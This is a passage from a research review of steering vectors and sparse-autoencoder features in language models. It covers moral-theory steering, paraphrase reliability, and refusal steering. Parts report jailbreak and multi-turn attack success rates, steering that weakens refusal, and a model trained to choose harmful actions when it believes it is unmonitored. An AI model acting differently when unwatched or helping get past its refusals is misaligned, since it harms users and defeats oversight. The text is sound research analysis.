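The geometry of the vectors suggests why they behave so similarly. Any two vectors can be split into a shared part s and a specific part d:

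v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d

If the vectors have equal length and cosine similarity c, the specific part d accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The similarity between the Kantian and utilitarian vectors was about 0.90 in Llama and Qwen and 0.85 in OLMo, so d accounts for 5% to 8% of the squared length. Taking the square root, d is roughly a quarter as long as the whole vector. For small edits, a pair of vectors should therefore separate the theories about a quarter as well as an edit of the same size made entirely along d.

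To find out what the shared component s represents, Xu and Sun recorded activations under two more instructions. One asked the model to apply an ethical framework without naming any, and the other added a paragraph with no moral content that was the same length as the definitions of the theories. At every layer, s pointed more towards the effect of the unnamed-framework instruction than towards the effect of the added paragraph, so s doesn't just come from a longer prompt. Instructions for virtue ethics and two kinds of social-contract theory also produced s. Xu and Sun interpret s as a request to apply some framework.

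Instructions to take an economic or a legal perspective also shared a large component, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the ethical component, s. Much of s may therefore represent being asked to reason from a named point of view, whether or not it is ethical.

When Xu and Sun added only the shared part, s, answers moved towards Kant in all three models, by between a seventh and a third of the effect of prompting. Random directions of the same length also moved answers that way, by about a tenth of the effect of prompting, because large disturbances lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian one. The effect of s was clearly larger than that of random directions only in OLMo. Because of this drift towards Kant, a utilitarian vector can make a model sound less utilitarian.

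The overlap depends on how researchers build the vectors. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained linear classifiers to separate sentences about a moral foundation from neutral sentences on a similar topic. In the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, the six resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.26. The average for a comparable set of non-moral concepts was 0.013, so the moral directions overlap somewhat, but far less than the Kantian and utilitarian vectors do.

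None of those sentences told the model to apply anything, which fits the view that the instruction produces much of the overlap. The comparison is loose because foundations aren't ethical theories and the models differ. With only 32 training pairs per foundation, noise could also have made the directions look less similar than they are. Reblitz-Richardson did not steer with the directions, so they might still have similar effects.

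The geometry is useful because behavior alone doesn't show what a vector represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on two models and five traits in which many vectors pointing in different directions produced equivalent behavior. A Kantian and a utilitarian vector could therefore produce identical answers even if they had little in common. The high cosine similarity makes a shared component the more likely explanation here.

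### Tone vectors and a partial remedy

The tone experiment tests whether this way of building vectors can separate two rivals. The optimistic and pessimistic vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.2 to 0.5, so roughly 25% to 40% of their squared length was specific to one tone. At twice their natural length, their effect exceeded the margin in all three models under both graders, and was between 25% and 40% of the effect of tone prompts. Each vector moved the answers towards its own tone.

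At matched multiples of natural length, the tone vectors usually separated their targets much better than the theory vectors did, so neither the recipe nor the choice of layer can fully explain the failure with theories. However, tone is in some ways an easier target than an ethical theory, because optimism and pessimism are opposites and a few changed words can reveal either, while a Kantian argument needs several connected steps. The tone vectors also did not pass in Llama at their natural length, and Xu and Sun did not test them at the low strengths of the main experiment.

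One remedy is to remove the shared part and steer only along d, the difference between the two theories' vectors. At its natural length, d recovered only about a tenth of the effect of prompting, no more than a random direction as long as the original vectors. Stronger edits that stayed within the limits on lost coherence and factual accuracy recovered between a quarter and four tenths of that effect, compared with at most an eighth for a random direction of similar length. At eight times the natural length, Llama and Qwen reached just under half but exceeded those limits, and OLMo kept generating text until it hit the maximum output length.

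For each situation, Xu and Sun took the exact difference between the model's activations under the Kantian and utilitarian prompts and added it at layer 20. At natural length, this worked no better than the averaged direction, so averaging across situations doesn't explain the gap.

They then replaced the last prompt token's activations at every layer with those from a prompt that defined one of the theories. The model's prediction for the first word of its answer exactly matched its prediction under that prompt, but its complete answers recovered almost none of the separation. In 9 of 16 cases in Llama and 6 of 16 in Qwen, the Kantian and utilitarian replacements led to the same answer.

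This is because a transformer's attention heads can use the words "Kantian deontology" and the definition that follows as the model generates each token. An edit at the last prompt token and the tokens after it leaves the earlier positions as they were under the neutral instruction. This suggests that a method meant to match a prompt needs to supply information at several positions. Xu and Sun suggest prefix tuning, which trains extra vectors that the model processes as if they came before the prompt, but they did not test it.

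### Distinct directions with similar effects

Earlier work found that a model can encode moral theories differently without those differences being useful for steering. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained linear classifiers on the five parts of the ETHICS benchmark, using activations from six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. If the models had only one direction for "good" and "bad", a classifier trained on one part should work on all the others. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology classifier was right 67% of the time on virtue questions, but the commonsense morality classifier was right only 51% of the time on justice questions, which is close to guessing.

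The transfer could be uneven simply because each part of ETHICS has its own question format, which a classifier may learn. When Xu and colleagues reworded the questions without changing their meaning, the classifiers' predictions on the original and reworded questions correlated only weakly. Steering along the classifiers' directions changed whether the model preferred option A or option B but did not improve its moral accuracy. Xu and colleagues accept that the classifiers rely partly on surface features, but they still consider the transfer pattern robust as a description.

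Xu and colleagues also found that models answered less consistently when the deontology and utilitarianism classifiers confidently disagreed, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.36 in three models. They did not control for question difficulty, so difficult questions could have produced both the disagreement and the inconsistency. Another possible explanation is that the two theories compete inside the model.

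The abstract of *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports a similar result for six moral systems in 13 open models. Each system has its own direction, but the directions lie in a small shared subspace and can substitute for one another in steering. The abstract describes this subspace as one of endorsement, whereas Xu and Sun describe their shared component as a request to apply a framework. These may be different things, since the two experiments used different contrasts. In both experiments, finding a separate direction for a theory did not give control over that theory alone.

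### What follows for Yuan and for Shi

Xu and Sun argue that Yuan et al. and Shi attribute their effects to a theory or framing without testing a competing one. Both studies contrast the two sides with each other, so the criticism applies less directly to them than to a vector built by contrasting one side with a neutral instruction.

Xu and Sun's weak results are little evidence against the full method of Yuan and colleagues, which edits many layers using directions from activations recorded while one theory's pathway is gated. Xu and Sun tested only one layer. When Yuan and colleagues used only the best single layer in Llama 2, the average miss from the target score rose from 2.2 to 10.3 percentage points. Xu and Sun also took their directions from prompted activations, which worked worse for Yuan and colleagues. With those directions, Llama 2's utilitarian score never fell clearly below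 50%, even when the target was 0%.

Their measurement is harder to defend, because the main score records which theory is named in the model's answer. Human readers found that the reasons usually matched the name, but the name comes first and can influence the reason that follows. The name may therefore act as a prompt, and prompts are known to separate the theories. The edit could then work by changing only the theory's name. That would still be useful for someone who accepts the fixed format, but it might not carry over to answers that name no theory.

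Shi avoids much of the criticism by claiming less, and calls the framings "rule-based" and "consequence-based" instead of naming the theories. The paper uses the separate direction for the verdict as a control, in addition to random vectors.

That control gives a mixed result. On rule-framed questions where the correct answer was "acceptable", the verdict direction had a standardized effect of 1.06, about the same as the framing direction's 1.03, but the verdict direction's raw effect was about half as large. Shi also reports that adding the framing direction made "acceptable" more likely for all four kinds of question, which strengthens the suspicion that this direction pushes the model towards that answer in general.

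The framing direction may also contain other differences. The dataset balances framing and verdict overall but not within each source benchmark, so a question's source partly predicts its framing, as Shi acknowledges. A competing-target test would need answers with written reasons, graded separately for their use of rules and of outcomes.

### Applying the test to SAE features

Xu and Sun tested only vectors computed directly from activations, in English and in fairly small models. Trained edits and SAE features might separate the theories better. An SAE could have one feature for being asked to apply a theory and others for duties or welfare, which would let an experimenter leave the first out of the edit.

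How researchers choose features would matter a great deal. Yu and colleagues combined the ten features closest to a dense vector. For a Kantian vector whose squared length is more than 90% shared, that rule would probably select features for the shared request. Choosing the features closest to d should work better, although d may be harder to estimate accurately because it is a small difference between two large vectors.

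Moral foundations are less clearly rivals than Kantian and utilitarian reasons, since a person can care strongly about both loyalty and authority. An experimenter could still compare them by building a set of features for each foundation, steering with each set in turn, and checking whether the loyalty features raise the loyalty rating more than the authority features do.

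## The same edit on reworded and unfamiliar prompts

Most of the effects described so far are averages over many prompts, and an average can hide prompts on which an edit backfires. For example, if an edit raises the log odds of the intended answer by 3 on 60 out of 100 prompts and lowers them by 1 on the other 40, the average change is still an increase of 1.4.

### Prompts that move the wrong way

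Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how steering affected each prompt. They built dense vectors for 40 traits and behaviors, such as sycophancy and willingness to accept new goals, and tested them on two-option questions in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen1.5 14B. For each question, they steered at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the vector, and fitted a line to the log odds of the intended answer. For several behaviors, the slope was negative on almost half of the questions, meaning that the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

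Some of this variation came from the answer labels. Many vectors worked better when the intended answer had one particular label, and the favored label differed between behaviors. This happened even though the training data was balanced, with the intended answer labeled "A" as often as "B".

Tan and colleagues also added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behavior, either in the system message or before the user's question. Behaviors that were easy to steer with the original prompts were usually easy to steer with the new ones (rank correlations were 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), but the effects were smaller on average, especially in Qwen. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for moral editing, which often aims to make a model do something it normally wouldn't. Adding an instruction also differs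 from paraphrasing, so these results don't show what happens when someone rewords the same question.

### What predicts reliability

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the activations used to compute each vector. Braun (2025) extended the work in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Both used 36 of the same behaviors and the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Each vector was computed from 250 questions and tested on 500 others. The training prompts were written in seven ways, and steering had the opposite of the intended effect on 29% to 43% of test questions, depending on which was used. For individual behaviors the share ranged from 3% to 50%, the rate expected from a direction unrelated to the behavior.

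Two geometric properties predicted which behaviors could be steered well. The first is directional agreement. Let Δᵢ be the difference in activations between the intended and the opposite answer to question i. The steering vector s is the average of these differences, and directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between Δᵢ and s. If the differences point in many directions, they partly cancel out and s represents few of them well.

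The second property is how well s separates the two kinds of answer. Braun projected the activations onto the line along s and computed

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation for each kind of answer. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviations are 2, d′ is 1. With bell-shaped groups, a random activation from the intended group would then fall on the wrong side of a random one from the other group about a quarter of the time.

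Across the 36 behaviors, both properties correlated significantly with the average effect and with the share of questions that moved the wrong way. A single difference Δᵢ was typically about twice as long as s for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences were equally long, these ratios would imply an average agreement of about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviors and below 0.25 for the least steerable, so even the best vectors fit their examples only loosely. For the six most steerable behaviors, 9.5% to 22.5% of questions still moved the wrong way, depending on the training prompts.

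These properties help predict which behaviors will steer well, but they don't identify the individual prompts that will fail. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts failed prompts by their activations. In the most common type of failure, the activation already pointed away from the steering direction. This type made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the model family. Another 10% to 35% looked the same as successful prompts on all five properties measured, so screening prompts in advance would miss them.

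### Where a single direction fails

A steering vector adds the same shift to every prompt, but the later layers don't respond to it in the same way. For a small edit, the change in log odds on prompt i is approximately

change on prompt i ≈ α (s · gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the direction in which the log odds of the intended answer rise fastest on that prompt. The prompt moves the wrong way whenever s and gᵢ are more than 90 degrees apart. If two prompts have opposite gᵢ, no single vector can help with both.

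Braun argues that vectors are unreliable for behaviors that the model doesn't represent along one direction, and that better training prompts therefore can't fix the problem. The evidence is that vectors built from the seven kinds of training prompt had cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well on average and were unreliable for the same behaviors.

Two other results in the thesis complicate this account. Adding an instruction to the training prompts made the differences Δᵢ agree much more closely, so ten pairs were usually enough to fix the vector's direction, but the resulting vectors were no more reliable. A likely reason is that every pair contained the same instruction, much as Xu and Sun's ethical vectors shared a request to apply some framework. High agreement can therefore come from the training template instead of the behavior. The vectors also often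 failed on different questions, and for some pairs of vectors the effects on individual questions were negatively correlated. The training prompts therefore influence which questions the vectors fail on.

Braun also reports that trained linear classifiers could separate the two kinds of answer almost completely, even for behaviors that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a better steering direction exists, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and in that many dimensions a linear classifier can separate 1,000 points under almost any labeling. The evidence on geometry is also correlational and comes from one older model answering multiple-choice questions.

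### Whether SAE features follow meaning or words

A simpler reason an SAE feature can fail on a paraphrase is that it tracks a word that usually accompanies the concept. Shi's classifier for moral framing had a similar weakness and fell to near chance on new phrasings. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested features that seemed to detect step-by-step reasoning.

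They argue that the penalty on active features favors such cue words. Suppose a cue word adds a vector of length 3 along one direction, and the reasoning adds a vector of the same length spread over nine directions, with 1 unit in each. A penalty that shrinks every activation by 1 leaves 2 units of the cue and none of the reasoning. This is a simplified model of an SAE, but it shows how a feature could separate reasoning from other text without representing the reasoning.

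For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best distinguished reasoning from ordinary web text. They found the words and short phrases that activated each feature most, then inserted a few into text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of features became significantly more active. This range includes weak responses and is based on the strongest result from several ways of inserting the words. In the 14 main combinations, between 23% and 66% of features responded strongly.

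The experimenters then examined 248 features that had passed this test. They used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, to suggest a possible explanation of what each feature detected and to write counterexamples to the claim that it detected reasoning. Some counterexamples were texts without reasoning that should activate the feature, and others were paraphrases of reasoning that had activated it. A text without reasoning counted if it produced at least half of the feature's highest original activation, and a paraphrase counted if it reduced the activation below 5% of that maximum. All 248 features failed. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a textbook problem.

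A test this strict needs a positive control, a feature already known to follow meaning, to show that a feature can pass. Ma and colleagues also don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features. Amplifying the top three features didn't improve performance on two reasoning benchmarks. Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal or harmful, but amplifying one feature cut accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%.

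If a paraphrase doesn't activate a feature, clamping that feature to zero does nothing, but adding a fixed amount of its direction still has an effect. Suppressing a "harm" feature is therefore more vulnerable to rewording than adding its direction, at least in this respect.

### The same test for moral features

To test whether a "harm" feature responds to meaning or just to certain words, an experimenter could insert "harmful" into a passage about radio interference and rewrite an account of cruelty without words like "hurt" or "victim". A "fairness" feature should stay inactive on "fair weather" and respond to a story in which a parent gives one child the whole cake. The inserted words need non-moral meanings in context. Adding "torture" to a travel guide may change what the text is about, so a response to it would not show that the feature ignores meaning.

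In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) ran the cue-word half of this test on features for moral content in general. They used 14 SAEs trained on seven models, and 227 pairs of short phrases that five annotators had checked. Some pairs were moral, such as comforting versus mocking a crying child. Others involved manners, prudence, taste or evidence, or just described something good or bad.

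The features had been selected for distinguishing moral phrases from neutral ones. When the prompt ended in "is morally", their activity on descriptive phrases, such as one about a harvest, was 70% to 99% of their activity on moral ones. When Liga and colleagues removed "morally", activity on the moral phrases fell to between 1% and 33% of its earlier level. Results for other wordings fell in between.

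| Wording around a moral phrase | Feature activity compared with "is morally" |
|---|---|
| "… is ethically" | About four fifths |
| "… is socially" | About half |
| "… is logically" | About a third |
| "Morally speaking, … is" | Hardly more than with no cue word |

These features would be a poor basis for claims about moral reasoning, but the result partly reflects how Liga and colleagues looked for them. They read the features only at the last token, which was often "morally", so they could have missed features that respond to "mocking" earlier in the sentence. The original search also compared moral phrases ending in "morally" with neutral phrases with other endings. When they selected features by comparing moral phrases with phrases about other norms in the same wording, the features followed content much better in 11 of the 14 SAEs. Removing features chosen in a similar way weakened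 moral judgments on new phrases, even those without the cue word, by 5% to 10% in four of ten SAEs, and had little effect on other judgments.

The SAEs also failed to capture most of the change between the two versions of a phrase. With the cue word present, 13 of the 14 SAEs reconstructed that change less accurately, on average, than predicting no change would have. The information was available in the models themselves, which gave the annotators' answer the highest probability 81% to 92% of the time when asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned.

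No one seems to have tested a "harm" or "fairness" feature on reworded prompts, but *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) provides a method. The researchers gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. Of 1,347 easy-to-interpret features in Gemma 2 2B, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less. Human raters confirmed that the new passages that failed to activate features closely resembled the originals.

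This result is much more encouraging than the one for reasoning features, but the test was also easier. The new passages were not designed to make a feature fail, and Tian and colleagues had already excluded rare features and features that didn't respond to shortened versions of their own examples. Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, which matters because researchers often use them to find narrower concepts.

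### Vectors from a single example

Some steering vectors work surprisingly well on new prompts. In the post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, the experimenters built each vector from one prompt and a target answer, without averaging. They adjusted the vector step by step to make that answer more or less likely.

The experimenters used a model trained to choose harmful actions when a scenario implied that no one was monitoring it, and harmless ones otherwise. They optimized each vector on one scenario in which the model behaved well. Adding the best vector switched the model to the harmful action in 93.4% of harmless cases, and subtracting it switched the model to the harmless action in 83.4% of harmful cases. Subtracting it where the model already behaved well changed only 1.1% of choices. An earlier vector, made from averaged activations,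 had caused harmful choices whether they added or subtracted it.

So one example can be enough to find a direction that works across many scenarios. But these figures are for the best of several vectors, and the results varied with the training example, as they did in the post's tests on refusal. Training had also given the model a sharp switch between two kinds of behavior, which may be easier to find than a direction for fairness. All the scenarios came from one dataset, and each offered two options.

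Even a vector built from far more data can fail when the format changes. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a vector optimized on 48,000 examples of a numerical task. It worked on new numbers but failed on numbers written as English words.

Edits that transfer broadly can also be less specific. Liga and colleagues built a direction from acceptable and unacceptable examples of manners, prudence, taste and evidence. Adding it made all 14 models judge moral phrases more favorably, with or without the word "morally". But it raised the ratings of both the better and the worse version of each phrase, and of descriptive phrases too. The edit generalized well as a push towards approval, but this doesn't show that it improved moral judgment.

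### A minimum test for paraphrase

A basic test could use 200 situations that were not used to build the edit, each written in five ways. People should confirm that the rewordings keep the meaning, and at least two of the five should avoid the moral vocabulary of the training examples. The experimenter should fix the edit's direction, layer and strength before the test. Another set of texts should use the same moral vocabulary without the moral content, to show whether the edit depends on those words.

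The test also needs at least two formats that the experimenter didn't use to build or tune the edit, like the values questionnaire that Yu and colleagues used in their tests. One could reverse the answer scale or relabel the options. Another should ask for free text, scored by graders who don't know whether the model was steered.

For situation i and wording j, let Δᵢⱼ be the steered score minus the unsteered score, with positive values in the intended direction. The report should give, separately for each format:

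- the average of Δᵢⱼ
- the share of prompts with Δᵢⱼ below zero, beside the same figure for random vectors of equal length
- the share of situations in which at least one wording moves the wrong way
- the share of prompts on which the model's actual answer changes, in each direction

The last figure is needed because a shift in the wrong direction counts even if it is too small to change the answer. The third figure can be much larger than the second. If each wording has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the others, about 41% of situations will have at least one failure among their five wordings, and a user who rephrases a question a few times could easily find one.

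Rewordings of one situation are not independent evidence, so the margin of error should be calculated from the number of situations. With 200 situations and one wording of each, an observed failure rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 6% to 15%. With only 20 situations, the range would be about 3% to 30%, which is too wide to tell a fairly reliable edit from one that fails almost a third of the time.

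## Refusal: capability costs and resistance to jailbreaks

Jailbreaks are a harder test of steering than paraphrases, and because of them, researchers have tested steering more stringently on refusal than on any other value-related behavior. A judge can score most replies by checking whether they provide what the model should have withheld.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often by turning up a single SAE feature. Their SAE had 24,576 features and read the residual stream after the sixth layer. To find candidates, they gave the model one plainly harmful request and kept the 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of its refusal. They clamped each candidate to 12 and counted refusals on 250 prompts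 from Wild Guard, a benchmark of safe and harmful requests, some disguised as role-play or research.

This procedure chooses a feature by its effect, so it doesn't depend on a label. Without steering, the model refused about 58% of the harmful prompts. Only two features raised that rate above 75%, 22373 (to 97%) and 20528 (to 84%). O'Brien and colleagues used feature 22373 for their main tests. The table gives results on the full benchmarks. GSM8K is a set of school math problems, and the system prompt is a standing instruction to be responsible and to resist repeated attempts at persuasion.

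| Control | Harmful prompts refused | Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Feature 22373 clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature 22373 clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Feature 20528 clamped to 12 | 79.1% | not reported | 19.5% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
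| System prompt | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |

In the multi-turn attacks, another language model talks to Phi-3 Mini for up to ten turns, starting with innocent questions and gradually moving towards a harmful goal. There were five goals, with about 100 conversations for each. Clamping the feature to 12 cut the success rate by 23 percentage points, but this measurement is unreliable. Two of the experiments appear to use the same system prompt, and its single-turn scores are identical in both, but the multi-turn attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time in the first and 71.2% in the second. O'Brien and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge.

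In tests with two automated attacks, the edit's protection depended heavily on whether the attacker could respond to it. The first attack adds a computed string of text to a harmful request. Clamping both features to 6 cut its success rate from 54% to 3% and lowered the MMLU score by seven points, with almost no loss in math. However, the experimenters had computed the strings against unsteered models. In the second attack, a language model keeps rewriting its prompt after seeing the steered model's replies. With feature 22373 clamped to 6, this attack still succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 91% without steering. Clamping the feature to 12 reduced the success rate to 10% but also lowered the model's MMLU score by almost half.

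### Where the losses come from

O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers, so needless refusals can't explain its lower benchmark scores. On MMLU, the model chose option C far too often. The steering was meant to make the model safer, but it lowered accuracy in every subject, including ethics. Accuracy fell from 73% to 37% on questions about moral disputes and from 56% to 23%, about the level of guessing, on questions about moral scenarios.

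The SAE's imperfect reconstruction isn't the main cause either, since passing activations through the SAE without an edit changed each benchmark score by at most about three points. Turning up a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety, also lowered the benchmark scores, in some cases more than the refusal feature did. With the philosophy feature turned up, the model responded to a request for the email address of the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles by describing them as the creation of "the artist and philosopher Alan Turing". Forcing almost any feature to stay on at high strength may do this kind of damage. That would fit Anthropic's finding that MMLU scores dropped when the steering strength went outside a certain range, which was the same for all 29 features it tested.

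The choice of feature also made the trade-off look worse than it had to. In the first screening, the unsteered model refused harmful prompts 52 percentage points more often than safe ones. O'Brien and colleagues chose feature 22373, which increased refusals most but narrowed that gap to 32 points, making the model less able to tell the two kinds of request apart. Feature 20528 widened the gap to about 67 points.

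Milder steering worked better in Llama-3.1-8B. Clamping one feature to 1.5 raised refusals of harmful prompts from 60% to 73% and refusals of safe prompts from 3% to 7%. The MMLU score fell by 2.4 points and the GSM8K score rose slightly. At twice that strength, the model refused 82% of harmful prompts but solved only 7% of GSM8K problems.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried multiplying the feature's existing activation in Phi-3 Mini, which should not affect prompts where the feature is inactive. They tested this on XSTest, a benchmark that includes safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a computer process. Multiplying the activation by 250 raised refusals of these safe questions from 22% to 56%, while refusals of harmful ones fell by two percentage points. The feature was evidently already active on many harmless prompts, so amplifying it could not separate them from harmful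 ones.

### Checks that miss a weakness to jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, studied edits with the opposite purpose, reducing needless refusals. A model might refuse to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, for example. Their test separates three kinds of specificity:

- General specificity means that the edit preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, such as math.
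- Control specificity means that it preserves a closely related behavior, in this case refusing harmful requests.
- Robust specificity means that it preserves that related behavior under changed conditions, including jailbreaks.

For each kind, they subtracted the unsteered model's score from the steered model's. They tested five methods of building dense vectors on four chat models. They left out SAE features because earlier comparisons had found that these steered less well. The table gives each unsteered score in percent, followed by the range of changes across the five methods in percentage points. The safety score is 100 minus the harmfulness score that Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, assigned to the replies.

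| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on the same requests with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 97 (−10 to +1) | 55 (−30 to −19) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84 (+4 to +10) | 88 (−3 to +5) | 60 (−18 to −5) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68 (+16 to +32) | 95 (−8 to +1) | 92 (−15 to −8) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 (+9 to +18) | 92 (+4 for all five) | 60 (−16 to −10) |

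The clearest case is Gemma, which all five methods made easier to jailbreak. A developer who didn't test jailbreaks would have approved the edits, because they also made the model more helpful and slightly safer on plain harmful requests, and hardly changed its MMLU and GSM8K scores.

Goyal and Daumé had partly accounted for this problem when they built these vectors. For four of the five methods, they included examples of the model refusing harmful requests in the data used to compute the vector. The fifth makes its vector perpendicular to a direction that separates harmful from harmless requests. Leaving out the refusal examples gave similar results, so including them offered little protection. They also chose the steering strength by how well the model separated harmless from plainly harmful requests, a test that doesn't measure vulnerability to jailbreaks.

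Their explanation is that a jailbreak disguises a harmful request, so its activations resemble those of a harmless one. A vector that increases compliance with harmless-looking requests then also increases compliance with the disguised request. In a two-dimensional projection of Qwen's activations, harmful requests with jailbreaks lie close to harmless ones. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the projection leaves out most of the original dimensions. The tests used 25 existing jailbreaks, each combined with 100 harmful requests. An attacker who could adapt to the steered model might succeed more often.

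### Harmless training data is not enough

A vector can weaken refusal even if its training data is harmless. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) built one vector from 100 harmless instructions to make models more compliant, and another to make them answer in JSON. They tested both on 400 harmful requests.

In Llama-3-8B, the compliance vector cut refusals on a set of harmless prompts from 2% to zero. It also raised the share of undisguised harmful requests that the model answered from 2% to 38.5%. In Llama 2 7B, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON output from 61% to 74%, and the share of undisguised harmful requests answered from zero to 11.5%.

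When the experimenters added an automated attack that rewrites each request, the attack's success rate against Llama 2 was 77% without steering, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The differences were smaller for two other attacks, which were tested on a sample of 50 requests. The JSON vector raised one attack's success rate from 10% to 14%, or two more requests. According to the abstract of the later conference version of *Steering Externalities*, vectors meant to improve truthfulness and reasoning also weakened the models' safeguards.

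Xiong and colleagues suggest that the damage happens in the first few words of a reply. A refusal usually opens with a stock phrase, and a vector for compliance or JSON makes other openings more likely. The model then tends to continue as it began. Consistent with this, the vectors changed next-token probabilities most at the start of the reply.

They also found that about 60% of steered harmful prompts crossed into the "harmless" side of a boundary drawn on a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of the activations. This is weaker evidence because t-SNE can distort distances. Xiong and colleagues also cite earlier research in which random directions and SAE features weakened refusal. Some of the harm may therefore come from disturbing the model in general, and measuring how much would require a comparison with random vectors of the same length.

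### Correcting a vector after building it

Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible*, reply that developers can remove most of this risk. They built dense vectors for three behaviors: corrigibility (accepting correction from developers), power-seeking and self-awareness. For each vector v, their method learns a direction r of length 1 and subtracts the part of v that lies along it:

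v* = v − (r·v)r

The search for r minimizes the loss of refusal on harmful prompts under two constraints. The new vector must have nearly the same effect as the old one on the intended behavior, and it must not make the model refuse more harmless prompts than it would without steering. The method combines all three aims in one quantity:

L = L_refusal + λ₁(L_effect − ε) + λ₂L_false

Here L_refusal measures lost refusals, L_effect measures the change in the intended behavior, ε is the change allowed, and L_false measures added refusals of harmless prompts. Each weight λ rises while its constraint is violated and falls while the constraint holds, so nobody has to set the weights by hand.

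The table gives the average attack success rate across the three behaviors and seven conditions, which were plain harmful requests and six kinds of jailbreak.

| Model | No steering | Original vectors | Known refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

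Removing the learned direction from the vectors helped much more than removing a direction in the residual stream that earlier research had found to strongly influence refusal. The correction also worked against three automated attacks that Li and Kasneci had not used in training. Under the most damaging attack, the original vectors at high strength raised its success rate in Qwen2.5-14B by 48 points, compared with 1.4 points for the corrected vectors.

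The corrected vectors produced an average of 105% of the intended effect in the smaller Qwen model, 113% in Llama and 88% in the larger Qwen model. On XSTest, they raised refusals of safe prompts by at most 3.2 points over the unsteered model. Both constraints were needed. Without them, the correction for corrigibility in Llama raised needless refusals by 50 points, and the model refused so much that its corrigibility score collapsed.

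This is a strong practical result, but it doesn't establish that the original vectors contained a separate harmful part. Because the method can choose any r, it can turn v towards any direction less than 90 degrees away. In a toy example, v = (1, 0), where the first number is the intended behavior and the second is refusal, so v has no effect on refusal. Removing r = (0.8, −0.6) leaves (0.36, 0.48). Rescaling this to the original length, as the method's general formula does, gives (0.6, 0.8), so the removal has added a strong push towards refusal that v did not have.

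Something similar may have happened in both Qwen models, where attacks succeeded less often with the corrected vectors than without steering. Li and Kasneci acknowledge that their objective rewards stronger refusal than the unsteered model has. The experiment therefore shows that a safer vector with nearly the same intended effect exists close to the original, which is what a developer needs. Whether the harm was a distinct component, which depends on the model's internal structure, remains open.

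### Side effects by method and model

Attack success is only one possible side effect. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured many at once. They steered three chat models to refuse less, to invent or contradict fewer facts, or to show less social bias, and tested them on 17 datasets, including ones for commonsense morality and political views. They summarize the side effects of an edit, which they call entanglement, as

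E = √(average of (steered score − unsteered score)²)

where the average covers the datasets outside the edit's target. A small value of E can hide a large change. If one score out of 16 moves by 20 points and the others stay the same, E is only 5. Improvements also count towards E, so a high value means that the edit was imprecise, which isn't always harmful.

The table gives the improvement in the target behavior divided by E for two of the three targets, so higher numbers are better. The methods differ in how they find a direction and how they use it. "Difference" means a difference between averages, and "variation" means the direction along which the activations, or differences between them, vary most.

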